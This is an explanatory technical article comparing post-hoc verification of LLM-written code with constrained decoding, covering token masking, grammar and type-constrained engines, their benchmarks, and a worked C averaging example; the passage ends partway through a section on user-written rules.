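# Verifying code after a language model writes it, compared with constraining the model as it writes

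## Two points at which machine-written code can be checked

Large language models write computer programs from plain English requests by predicting text one small piece at a time. This process does not guarantee that the program will compile or do what the user wanted. Someone who needs a guarantee can have the code checked at two points. In post-hoc verification, a tool examines the whole program after the model has finished and tries to prove a property of it or find a case where the property fails. In constrained decoding, a checker runs as the model writes and, at each step, blocks the pieces of text that would break a stated rule.

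Checking machine-written code is pressing because models now write much of the code that companies put into production, and human reviewers struggle to keep up. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding tools and found that code review became the bottleneck where the tools were autonomous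 agents.

One small function will serve as the example throughout. The request is for a C function, `int average(int *a, int n)`, that returns the integer average of an array. Here `a` is the address of the array's first element and `n` is the number of elements. A typical first attempt looks like this:

```c
int average(int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
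    return sum / n;
}
```

It looks fine, and on most inputs it is.

### How a model writes a program

A language model works with tokens, short strings such as `int`, ` sum` or ` <=`, which come from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. For the purpose of checking code, a model can therefore be treated as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one, which is how Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*.

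Suppose the model has written the example as far as `for (int i = 0; i`. It might now give ` <` a probability of 0.93 as the next token, ` <=` 0.04 and ` !=` 0.02, with the remaining 0.01 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.) The software around the model then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At the probabilities above, about one draw in 25 yields ` <=`, which makes the loop run one time too many and read memory past the end of the array.

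The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a special end token, which has a probability at every step like any other token, or when it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

The ordinary loop never goes back, so a bad token stays and the model has to continue from it. The loop also contains no representation of the rules of C. The model has learned a great deal about C from its training, but only as tendencies. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, likewise notes that models predict the next token and have no built-in mechanism to guarantee that the code obeys a constraint. Lowering the temperature does not add such a mechanism. The most likely token is roughly the one that usually comes next in similar code. `int sum = 0` is very common in such code, but it is a mistake in this function.

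With the two possible checks put in, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The model scores every token in the vocabulary, given the request and the text so far.
2. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. **First point of checking:** a constraint checker works out which tokens would break the rule, and the software sets their probability to zero.
4. The software picks one of the tokens that remain and appends it.
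5. If that was the end token, generation stops; otherwise the procedure returns to step 1.
6. **Second point of checking:** a verifier takes the finished program and tries to prove or refute the property.

Without steps 3 and 6 this is ordinary generation. The list of forbidden tokens in step 3 is the mask for that step.

The constraint checker only ever has an unfinished program to check. The fragment `for (int i = 0; i` is not valid C, and neither is almost any other beginning of a C function. The checker therefore has to test whether at least one continuation would turn the text into a program that obeys the rule. A beginning that has such a continuation is called a viable prefix. For example, an `average` function with no `return` statement yet is still viable, because the statement can be added later.

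A verifier has the whole program and can check how its parts fit together, but it runs only after the model has used the computation needed to write it. If the proof fails, someone has to discard the program, fix it by hand, or send the verifier's error message back to the model for another try, which is called a repair loop.

People disagree about whether to focus on checking code as the model writes it or afterwards. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues for enforcing security rules during generation. His objection to verifying afterwards is more about people than logic. Unless the whole pipeline is automatic, developers have to keep confirming specifications and adjudicating failures, and developers who let a model write their code tend to accept whatever they are given. The objection has force, but someone also has to write the rules for a constraint checker, and applying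 a security rule earlier doesn't make it easier to write correctly.

### Five ways to get an average wrong

Either check works better on some kinds of error than on others. The example can go wrong at five levels, and a program that passes every check at one level may still fail at the next.

The lowest level is **syntax**. If the `for` line is missing its closing parenthesis, the text is not a C program. C's grammar alone determines this, regardless of what the code means.

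The next thing to check is **types**. The line `return a / n;` is grammatical, but a compiler rejects it because `a` is an address, and C does not allow a program to divide an address by a number. To detect the error, a checker needs the type of `a`, which is given several lines earlier.

A program that compiles can still perform **unsafe operations** when it runs. The loop with `i <= n` reads past the end of the array. The typical version above contains two more unsafe operations. If `n` is 0, it divides by zero. If the array holds two elements of 2,000,000,000 each, their sum is 4,000,000,000, which exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value of an ordinary 32-bit `int`. The addition overflows, which is undefined behavior in C, even though the average would fit in an `int`. Declaring `sum` as a 64-bit `long long` prevents the overflow for every array whose length fits in `n`. Livshits reports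 that missing bounds checks and missing overflow protection are common faults in C code from language models.

The fourth level is a **wrong result**. If the loop starts at `i = 1` instead of `i = 0`, the function skips the first element and returns 2 for an array of two fives. Every operation is legal, but the program lacks functional correctness because it does not compute what the user asked for. Researchers usually estimate functional correctness by running the program on tests that the model has not seen.

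Last, the **statement of what was wanted can be wrong**. The average of −1 and −2 is −1.5. Integer division in C drops the fraction and gives −1, but a user who expected rounding down wanted −2. The phrase "integer average" doesn't specify which result is correct, or what the average of an empty array should be. A program can match the stated request perfectly and still not do what the user wanted, and no tool that compares the program with the statement will detect the error.

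Tests catch many unsafe operations and wrong results, but they cannot show that a program has no bugs, as *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even a two-element array of 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible contents. The typical version of `average` will pass every time if a tester tries only `{1, 2, 3}` and a few similar arrays.

### What a checker checks against

Both kinds of checker compare the program with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A specification can be as modest as "the text parses as C" or "the function never reads outside the array". Deng and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which rule out something bad, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, it is a safety property that `average` never accesses `a[n]`, and a liveness property that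 it eventually returns.

A contract is a specification attached to one function. It has a precondition, which must hold of the inputs when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold of the result when it ends. For the example a reasonable contract would be:

- **Precondition:** `n` is at least 1, and `a` points to `n` readable integers.
- **Postcondition:** the result is the exact sum of `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`, divided by `n`, with the fraction dropped.

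Under the contract, passing an empty array is now the caller's mistake, and the function has no obligations in that case. Overflow is still a bug in the function, because an array of two elements, each 2,000,000,000, satisfies the precondition, and the postcondition requires the *exact* sum. The contract also specifies that the fraction in −1.5 is dropped, though only the user can say whether that is the result they wanted.

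A contract can easily be too weak. Suppose the postcondition for an averaging function required only that the result lie between the smallest and largest elements. Every average meets that condition, but so does the first element, so a verifier would correctly accept a function whose entire body is `return a[0];`.

A checker is sound with respect to a property if it accepts only programs that have the property, and complete if it accepts every program that has it. If *T* is the set of programs that have the property and *C* is the set that the checker accepts, soundness means that *C* lies inside *T*, and completeness means that *T* lies inside *C*. Biagiola and colleagues use these definitions for constraint checkers, and they apply equally to verifiers once "accepts" is defined for each. A verifier accepts a program when it reports a proof. A constraint checker accepts a program when it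 would allow every token in the program, including the end token.

Soundness or completeness alone is of little use, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Both terms also depend on the property being checked. A checker that enforces the grammar of C exactly is sound and complete for "parses as C", but it is unsound for "compiles" because it accepts `return a / n;` even when `n` is undeclared.

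Incompleteness has different effects at the two points. For example, a checker for "never reads outside the array" might handle only loops that count up from 0, while a correct `average` might count down from `n - 1`. A verifier with this gap fails to prove the program safe, but the program still exists, and a programmer can inspect it, rewrite the loop or give the tool a hint. A constraint checker with the same gap allows only `0` after `int i =`, so the model cannot write that program and has to continue from a beginning to which it assigned a lower probability.

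Biagiola and colleagues argue that a constraint checker for a language with a complicated type system cannot be both sound and complete, so its designer must choose. They would keep soundness, because the guarantee depends on it, and then address the gaps in coverage, either by extending the checker to more of the language or by training the model to stay within the part the checker covers.

### Where the two methods come from

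Program proof is much older than constrained text generation. *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy's 2021 lecture at the Collège de France, traces it to three papers: Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's 1967 paper on assigning meanings to programs, and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare's paper opens with the claim, reproduced in Tušil's *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, that all the properties of a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction alone. Hoare supplied rules for the deduction and a notation that ties a program to what holds before and after it, the ancestor of today's contracts. He also gave separate axioms for different treatments of integer overflow, so the problem with `sum` was already recognized in 1969. Tools such as Dafny, Frama-C and Verus now do much of this reasoning automatically.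 *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) credits constrained generation to work from 2019, and from about 2021 researchers applied it to large models that write code. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) introduced a query language that derives masks from user-written conditions. It argued against generating first and validating later partly on grounds of money, since every discarded token uses computing time or incurs a fee. *SynCode* (2024) built masks from the grammars of programming languages, and in 2025 Mündler and colleagues went beyond grammar to enforce the type rules of TypeScript, a typed relative of JavaScript.

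## How token masking enforces a grammar

When the rule is a grammar, the constraint checker is a parser, the part of a compiler that works out how the pieces of a program fit together. An ordinary parser reads a finished file, but the parser in a constrained-decoding engine reads the program as the model writes it, keeping its state between tokens. PICARD, a system that Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau published in 2021, was an early use of incremental parsing on the output of language models.

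The parser adds four steps to the ordinary generation loop:

1. Before generation begins, the engine loads the grammar and puts the parser in its starting state.
2. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, the engine tests whether the text so far, *p*, followed by *t* is a viable prefix.
3. The engine sets the score of every token that fails to minus infinity. The softmax turns that score into a probability of exactly zero and divides the whole probability among the remaining tokens.
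4. Once the software has sampled a token, the parser reads its characters and moves to its next state, ready for step 2 again.

Let *P*(*t*) be the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *A* the set of tokens that pass the test. After step 3, a token in *A* has probability *P*(*t*) / Σ *P*(*u*), where the sum runs over every *u* in *A*. All other tokens have probability zero, and it must be exactly zero. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), which describes an engine for writing database queries, points out that only lowering the scores of bad tokens leaves them some probability and so voids the guarantee.

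### Why the viability test has an exact answer

Let *L* be the set of all complete texts that the grammar allows. A prefix *p* is viable if some continuation *s*, possibly empty, makes *ps* a member of *L*. The engine therefore allows a token *t* after *p* exactly when

*pts* ∈ *L* for some string *s*.

The condition for the end token is stricter, because *p* itself must already be in *L*. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines the mask by these two conditions. Arjmandi shows that if the engine required *pt* itself to be in *L*, it would forbid every first token of any language with no one-token sentences.

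There are infinitely many continuations, so an engine can't try them all. For context-free grammars it doesn't have to. A context-free grammar is a list of rules, each stating what one kind of phrase may consist of, regardless of what surrounds it. A few simplified rules for C might be:

```
statement   → for ( declaration expression ; expression ) statement
statement   → return expression ;
declaration → int name = expression ;
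expression  → name
expression  → expression < expression
expression  → expression ++
```

An Earley parser, named after Jay Earley, who published the method in 1970, keeps a list of every rule that could be in progress. A dot in each rule marks how far the text has got. After `for (int i = 0; i` the list includes these:

```
statement   → for ( declaration expression • ; expression ) statement
expression  → expression • < expression
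expression  → expression • ++
```

The next symbol can be any symbol right after a dot, here `;`, `<` or `++`. Three operations keep the list up to date. *Predict* adds the rules for any phrase that can come next, *scan* moves a dot past a symbol that has appeared in the text, and *complete* moves the dot past a finished phrase in every rule that needs that phrase next. The list is always finite because there are finitely many rules, dot positions and places in the text where a rule could have begun.

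If no rule still matches after a candidate token, no continuation exists, so the engine forbids the token. A rule that still matches guarantees a continuation only if every phrase it needs can end. A phrase whose only rule contains the phrase itself, for example, can never end. Hua and colleagues remove rules that need such phrases. The standard procedure first marks every phrase that has a rule made only of characters. It then marks every phrase that has a rule made only of characters and marked phrases, and repeats this step until it finds nothing new to mark. Finally, it deletes any rule that contains an unmarked phrase. Every rule that still matches can then be completed, and so can the rules that depend on it. The text therefore has "no error so far" exactly when it is "viable", and the mask is both sound and complete for the grammar.

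Arjmandi gets the same equivalence from an LR parser, which keeps unfinished phrases on a stack. Arjmandi also ran into a case where the precaution was missing. One database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the grammar's pattern for column names didn't include parentheses. Every beginning of the name passed the check, but no token could complete it. Within 100 generations, the engine reached a mask that forbade every token.

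### The average function, token by token

Here is what a mask for C's grammar does at several points in the `average` function.

| The text so far ends in | Candidate token | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for (int i = 0; i` | ` <` | allow | a comparison can follow a name |
| `for (int i = 0; i` | ` <=` | allow | equally grammatical, though it reads past the array |
| `for (int i = 0; i` | `)` | forbid | the loop header still needs its second semicolon |
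| `for (int i = 0; i` | `dx` | allow | it turns `i` into `idx`, and the grammar accepts any name |
| `for (int i = 0; i` | `nt` | allow | `int` can't stand here, but `integer` can |
| `i < n; i++` | ` sum` | forbid | the header has no closing parenthesis yet |
| `return` | ` a` | allow | dividing an address by `n` is a type error, not a syntax error |
| `return sum / n;` | end token | forbid | the function's brace is still open |
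| `return sum / n; }` | end token | allow | the text is a complete function |

In section 1's invented figures, ` <` had a probability of 0.93 after `for (int i = 0; i`, and ` <=` had 0.04. Suppose the forbidden tokens have a combined probability of 0.004. The engine divides the other probabilities by 0.996, so ` <` rises to about 0.934 and ` <=` to about 0.0402, which makes the off-by-one error slightly more likely. The mask blocks the missing parenthesis, but not the undeclared name, the overflow or the division by zero. The checker needs more than a fixed grammar to reject undeclared names or bad types.

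The guarantee also covers only programs that reach the end token. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that with an exact engine, any *completed* string belongs to the language, but nothing ensures that generation will terminate or that the program is right. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) had three small models write C++ with a limit of 500 tokens. Masking raised the share of programs that compiled by only one or two percentage points, for example from 73.5% to 75.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Sullivan and Koller attribute the remaining failures to the limit cutting programs off. Undeclared names and type errors probably account for some too, because the test was whether the program compiled.

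In the same experiment, masking worked much better for Bython, a variant of Python with braces that was rare in the models' training data. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20b, masking raised the share of programs that compiled from 13% to 72%, and the share that passed the tests from 10.8% to 46.9%. So a grammar mask is most useful when the model hasn't already learned the grammar.

Arjmandi's engine handles the cut-off by tracking how many tokens the shortest legal ending needs. When the remaining budget gets close to that number, the engine writes the ending itself. This ensures a grammatical program, but an `average` finished this way could easily return the wrong number. The method also requires control of the whole decoding loop, because an engine that can only supply masks to someone else's server can't append text.

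### When one token covers two symbols

The table doesn't show that a grammar's symbols and a model's tokens can have different boundaries. A grammar uses symbols such as `for`, `++` or a whole variable name, while a model's vocabulary is based on statistics about which characters occur together. A long name may take several tokens, and one token may end one symbol and begin the next, as `++)` and `];` do.

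After `sum += a[i`, the token `];` closes the index and ends the statement, so the grammar allows it. After `sum += (a[i`, the same token is illegal because the parenthesis is still open. To distinguish these cases, the engine has to check further down the stack of unfinished phrases, beyond the symbol it is currently parsing.

If an engine forbids every token that crosses a boundary between symbols, the model must write `]` and `;` as separate tokens, which it would seldom do by itself. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* found that such naive masking leads models to produce tokens to which they assign low probability. That paper credits the observation to earlier work on code generation by Poesia and colleagues, whose 2022 system Synchromesh had to fit model tokens to the symbols of programming languages. SynCode checked only the first two symbols in each token, which saved time but let some invalid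 tokens through.

Exact engines test the characters of the token one at a time. Most first split the work between a lexer, which groups characters into symbols, and a parser, which arranges the symbols into phrases. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, describe a lexer that uses derivatives. The derivative of a language with respect to a character *c* is the set of strings that can follow *c*:

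∂*c*(*L*) = { *w* : *cw* ∈ *L* }

For example, if *L* consists of one letter from `ab` followed by one from `cd`, the derivative with respect to `a` is the set containing `c` and `d`, and the derivative with respect to `c` is empty. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) explains how the idea extends to a whole grammar. The parser advances by taking one derivative per character, and a token is legal if the derivative after its last character is not empty. This is the viability test again, since the derivative after *pt* contains exactly the strings *s* for which *pts* is in *L*.

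Doing this separately for each of 128,000 or more tokens would be slow, so engines reuse work across tokens. The llguidance engine of Moskal and colleagues arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the grammar requires a number, the engine rejects `a` and skips `an`, `and` and `ant`. Its lexer handles all but 0.1% to 1% of the checks without the parser.

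XGrammar, a widely used engine, does part of the work in advance. For each position in the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always legal, tokens that are never legal, and tokens that depend on the context. It stores the first two groups and runs the parser only on the third, which includes `];`. Formatron, the engine in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), uses a similar cache. Preparing every position takes time, so XGrammar's successor, described in *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), builds most cache entries only when generation first reaches them.

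Sullivan and Koller instead group tokens that are interchangeable in the grammar. If `sum` is legal somewhere, `total` is too, so one check can cover both. For C++, this reduced the 128,256 tokens of a Llama vocabulary to 3,095 groups.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, remove the context-dependent group altogether. They prove that, for any given token, the parser states that accept it form a regular language, which a finite automaton can recognize in one pass. Their engine, PSC, merges the automata for all tokens into one. At each step, the merged automaton reads the stack once and gets a precomputed mask, regardless of vocabulary size. Preparation takes about 8 minutes for Java and up to 80 minutes and 255 GiB of memory for SQL, but it happens only once for each pair of grammar and vocabulary. PSC works only for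 deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once. The grammars of most programming languages can be put in that form.

### Checking only the token that was drawn

An engine can avoid computing the full mask by sampling first. It draws a token, and the parser checks only that token. If the token fails, the engine sets its probability to zero and draws again. The algorithm that Biagiola and colleagues reproduce for type checking works this way.

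Both procedures give the same distribution. If the software never redraws a rejected token, the chance that *t* is the first legal draw is *P*(*t*) divided by the total probability of the legal tokens, as it is with the full mask. In the example above, the first draw is legal 99.6% of the time, so the engine usually checks one token instead of 128,000.

The drawback of sampling first is delay, because a check on a drawn token can't begin until the model has finished, and the model can't run again until a token has passed. In the worst case, the engine has to check the whole vocabulary. Moskal and colleagues note that the delay is a particular problem on servers that generate many texts at once. A mask depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can compute it while the GPU is still running the model. Sampling first therefore makes sense when each check is slow and the model is usually right.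 Masking makes sense when the engine can compute the mask before the model finishes running, which gives it between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per token.

A full mask also shows when only one continuation is legal, so the engine can write that text without running the model. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) used this method on six JSON extraction tasks with a 2-billion-parameter model and needed 226 runs of the model instead of 343. JSON with a fixed schema has a lot of this forced text, such as field names, but C has less.

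### How long a mask takes

Published speeds for the same engine differ greatly. The table gives the time per mask in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond) for the Qwen2.5 vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens.

| Measured by | Grammar and hardware | XGrammar | llguidance | The team's own engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongmin Li and colleagues | Java; Xeon Gold 6348, one thread; mean | 302,422 | 1,408 | 2.4 (PSC) |
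| Yongmin Li and colleagues | SQL; same machine; mean | 299,969 | 865 | 2.5 (PSC) |
| Yongmin Li and colleagues | JSON schemas; same machine; mean | 29,470 | 72 | 2.2 (PSC) |
| Arjmandi | subset of SQL; server with an H100 GPU; median | 589 | 14.9 | 6.7 (GRID) |

One reason for the gap is that means and medians measure different things. In Arjmandi's test, the slowest 1% of masks took more than 31,000 microseconds with XGrammar, 15,900 with GRID and 1,200 with llguidance. GRID's median was only 6.7 microseconds, so the median doesn't reflect its slowest masks. The grammars also differ in size, and every team finds its own engine the fastest. Moskal and colleagues report about 50 microseconds per mask for llguidance on JSON schemas. Linzhang Li and colleagues, who built XGrammar-2, measured about 250 for llguidance on one tool-calling format and over 1,000 on another, using one thread of an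 AMD EPYC 9654. XGrammar-2 averaged 126 microseconds on a large collection of JSON schemas.

Sullivan and Koller measured the total time to generate C++ programs, which is what matters to a user. They used an H100 GPU, with 16 threads of a Xeon Gold 6430 for the grammar. XGrammar-2 increased the time per program from 1.42 to 2.14 seconds for the Llama model, and from 2.48 to 5.14 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the Java figure of 0.3 seconds per token, just nine tokens would account for all of the larger increase, so that figure is probably a poor guide to what an XGrammar user would see with C or C++.

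Batching makes the problem worse because the server has to wait for the slowest mask in the batch. With 16 programs at a time, gpt-oss-20b took an average of 10.49 seconds per C++ program under XGrammar-2 and 1.05 seconds without a mask. Grouping the tokens cut the masked time to 1.56 seconds. Masking has only recently become fast for full programming languages, but it already adds little time for JSON and tool calls. Linzhang Li and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 6% on function-calling tasks.

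These figures are for a grammar that stays fixed. To reject the undeclared `idx`, an engine could add each new variable to the grammar as the model declares it, but it would then have to reread the program under the new rules. Hua and colleagues measured how long this takes with Qwen3-8B, an 8,000-token text and 32 changes to the grammar, on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Each change took llguidance 49 milliseconds and XGrammar 501. Their method, which updates only the affected parts of the parser's list, took 3.8 milliseconds.

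Several engines have bugs that make them forbid legal code. Yongmin Li and colleagues ran engines over real programs and found that Formatron rejected about a third of the SQL samples, while llguidance failed to load the Go grammar, giving an error that it was too complex. Sullivan and Koller left llguidance out of their tests because it rejected valid C++. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports that some published engines masked legal tokens or never finished preparing simple grammars. These errors occur even though an exact mask has been proven to exist, so an engine needs testing on real code in the language it will enforce.

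### Schemas and grammars in commercial products

OpenAI brought constrained decoding to a mass market in August 2024 with Structured Outputs, which makes a model's answer follow a JSON schema the customer supplies. According to Moskal and colleagues, the company was using the llguidance engine to run it by May 2025. llguidance is also in Google's Chromium browser project and in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

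A JSON schema constrains code very little. It can require a `code` field that contains a string, but the string can hold any text, including a C function with a missing parenthesis. To mask tokens that would break the function's syntax, the engine needs a grammar for C. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can supply a grammar through vLLM or SGLang, two open-source servers that include both llguidance and XGrammar.

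## Enforcing types and safety rules while the program is being written

A constraint checker has to track the program's declarations as the model writes in order to block the undeclared names and type errors that a grammar mask lets through. Since 2023 researchers have built such checkers, first for names, then for types, and in 2026 for crashes such as division by zero. Stricter rules make it harder to work out whether an unfinished program can still be completed without breaking them.

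### Names that exist

Code editors have kept track of variables' types for years. When a programmer types a dot after a variable, a background program called a language server looks up the variable's type, and the editor lists that type's members. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues used this kind of analysis to constrain a model's output, a method they called monitor-guided decoding. When the model writes a dot after an object, the decoder allows only the names on the list. For example, a TypeScript array has a `length` but no `size`, so if `a` is an array, the model can continue `a.` with `length` but not with `size`.

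The method deals mainly with this one feature of a language. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, the method can also wrongly accept a long token that starts with a valid name but ends in something invalid. The single token `length(` would be an example, since `length` is a number and a program can't call a number.

### Finding an expression of the right type

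Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the constraint to most of what a type checker does. They had six open-weight models write TypeScript without constraints and classified the resulting compile errors. On average, 94% were failed type checks, which include undeclared names, and only 6% were syntax errors. Even a perfect grammar mask would have removed only that 6%. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the split may be different today.

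An ordinary type checker, like an ordinary parser, needs a finished program. Suppose the model is writing a TypeScript version of `average` and has written `return a` so far. The function must return a number and `a` is an array, so the types don't match. But `return a.length` and `return a[0]` would both compile, so the prefix is still viable.

To recognize such prefixes, Mündler and colleagues use what they call a prefix automaton. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves from state to state. Here each state holds a position in the grammar together with the names declared so far, their types, and the return type of the current function. If the text has several possible readings, the automaton is in several states at once. What makes it a *prefix* automaton is a condition on its states:

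> For every state *q* that some text leads to, there is a further text *s* that leads from *q* to an accepting state.

An accepting state is one in which the program is complete and well typed. Given this condition, a prefix is viable if at least one state remains after it is read. The parsers in the previous section worked the same way once their designers had removed the phrases that can never end.

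The automaton is a combination of smaller ones, for example one for numbers and one that accepts exactly the names in scope. The hard part to build is the one for an expression that must have a given type. In this unfinished program, `num` is a number, but the built-in function `parseInt` needs a string:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
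```

The checker handles the open expression as follows:

1. It looks up `num` among the declared names and finds the type `number`.
2. It looks up `parseInt` and finds that the argument must be a `string`.
3. It searches for a chain of operations that leads from `number` to `string`. Adding another number leads back to `number`, which doesn't help. The member `toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function gives a `string`.
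4. It allows the characters that begin a successful chain and forbids the rest.

The table compares a grammar mask with the type checker on five ways to continue.

| Continuation | Grammar mask | Type checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | forbid | forbid | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | allow | forbid | nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | allow | forbid | `num` is not a function |
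| `, 10)` | allow | forbid | the first argument is still a number |
| `.toString()` | allow | allow | the argument is now a string |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` when nothing constrained it. With the checker in place it wrote `.toString()`, and the program compiled.

Step 3 could go on forever, because every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value, and that function has its own `valueOf`, and so on. The search therefore skips a type that is more deeply nested than both the start and the goal, unless it contains a basic type that the search hasn't reached yet. In the example, it skips `() => number` and follows `() => string`. Whenever the search succeeds, a real expression exists, because the model can fill in any missing arguments with literal values. But the search can miss a chain that passes through very complicated types. The checker is therefore sound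 but incomplete, and it will sometimes reject a program that would have compiled.

### What the type constraints changed

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests. The table gives their results for writing programs from a description on HumanEval, where each model attempted 159 tasks four times. The three middle columns count the programs that failed to compile. The grammar column is an ideal case, calculated as if a mask had made every program with a syntax error compile.

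| Model | No constraint | Ideal grammar mask | Type constraints | Share passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

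Across writing code and translating it from Python combined, type constraints removed 75.3% of compile errors on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for writing and 5.0% for translation. For the stronger models, this is mostly because few programs needed the constraints to compile. Of the 21 programs from Qwen2.5 32B that compiled only after a constrained retry, 15 also passed their tests.

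The gain was larger for repair, in which a model tries to fix a program that didn't compile, given the error message. Gemma 2 2B had 292 such programs from HumanEval to repair. Afterward, 194 still didn't compile when the model ran without constraints, compared with 103 when it ran with them. Across all models, constraints raised the share of repaired programs that passed the tests by 37% in relative terms.

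Enforcing type rules can also fix a mistake in logic. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function that searches for the largest divisor of a number and returns it from inside a loop. If the loop never finds one, as with a negative input, the function returns nothing, which the type rules forbid. The checker prevented the function from ending after the loop, so the model added `return 1;`.

The set-up makes these results look somewhat better than they are. The prototype covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and regenerated only the others under constraints. The experiment therefore couldn't show any harm to programs that already compiled. The failed programs also got a second attempt, at a temperature of 1. Some of them would probably have compiled on a second attempt without constraints, which the comparison doesn't include. A later test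 of type constraints, discussed below under the model's choices, found lower functional correctness.

Most of the remaining errors came from programs the model never finished writing. CodeLlama, for example, tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker steered it to `.toString`, and the model then kept adding string operations until it reached the length limit. The guarantee holds only for programs the model finishes writing, as with grammar constraints.

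Type checking, with an unoptimized checker written in Python, increased the median time per program by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The software checked only the tokens it sampled, and with Gemma 2 2B the first sampled token passed 99.4% of the time. When Mündler and colleagues instead checked the whole vocabulary at each step, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle than speed. The prototype has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 427,000 in the official TypeScript compiler. It doesn't support user-defined classes or types, enums, or imports of most libraries, and most real projects use at least one of these. Someone would have to write and maintain a similar checker for each new language.

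### Designing the language to suit the checker

A team at Netflix avoided the coverage problem by designing its own language. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* describes sLua, a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, and a video game in which a model writes scripts for new spells and effects during play. Each script has to work the first time because no programmer is there to fix it if it crashes.

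The sLua checker is a tree of small parsers. Each parser handles one construct, such as an expression that must produce a string, and its grammar has blanks that the checker fills in from the program so far. If the program has declared two string variables, the grammar for string expressions lists those two names. When the text could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, and the checker removes a branch as soon as the text no longer matches it. sLua requires a type before every value, as in `local range: number = 5;`, so the expected type is set before the value begins and the tree stays small.

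The Netflix team also proved a guarantee that goes beyond types: every script the method completes will stop and will run without errors. The proof relies on a carefully designed set of 55 game functions and on sLua's restrictions. sLua has no null pointers, recursive functions or data structures that grow, and it limits how many times a loop can run. These restrictions rule out a lot of ordinary code. For example, sLua has only fixed-size tables, so by itself it can't express an `average` that takes an array of any length.

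The team tested the method on eight themes, with ten attempts at each, using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. The constrained model produced a valid set of scripts more often than either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the same model without constraints. It failed only when generation ran past 1,500 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself. When each method could also retry after a failure, however, Claude had more sets in the top band for quality, with 38 of 80 compared with 33 for the constrained model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged quality, which may have biased the scores. Constraints slowed generation from 18.89 to 7.64 tokens per second.

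### Rules that a user can write

Both of these checkers have their rules built in, so adding a rule means changing the code that reads the text. Mündler and colleagues, for example, had to adjust their checker in two places to handle operator precedence, because `1 + 2.toString()` applies `toString` to the 2 and not to the sum. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the rules from the code that reads the text. The user supplies a grammar and *pruners*, functions that remove rule-breaking programs from a set of programs. The framework works out which programs the current text could still become, applies the pruners, and checks whether any programs are left.

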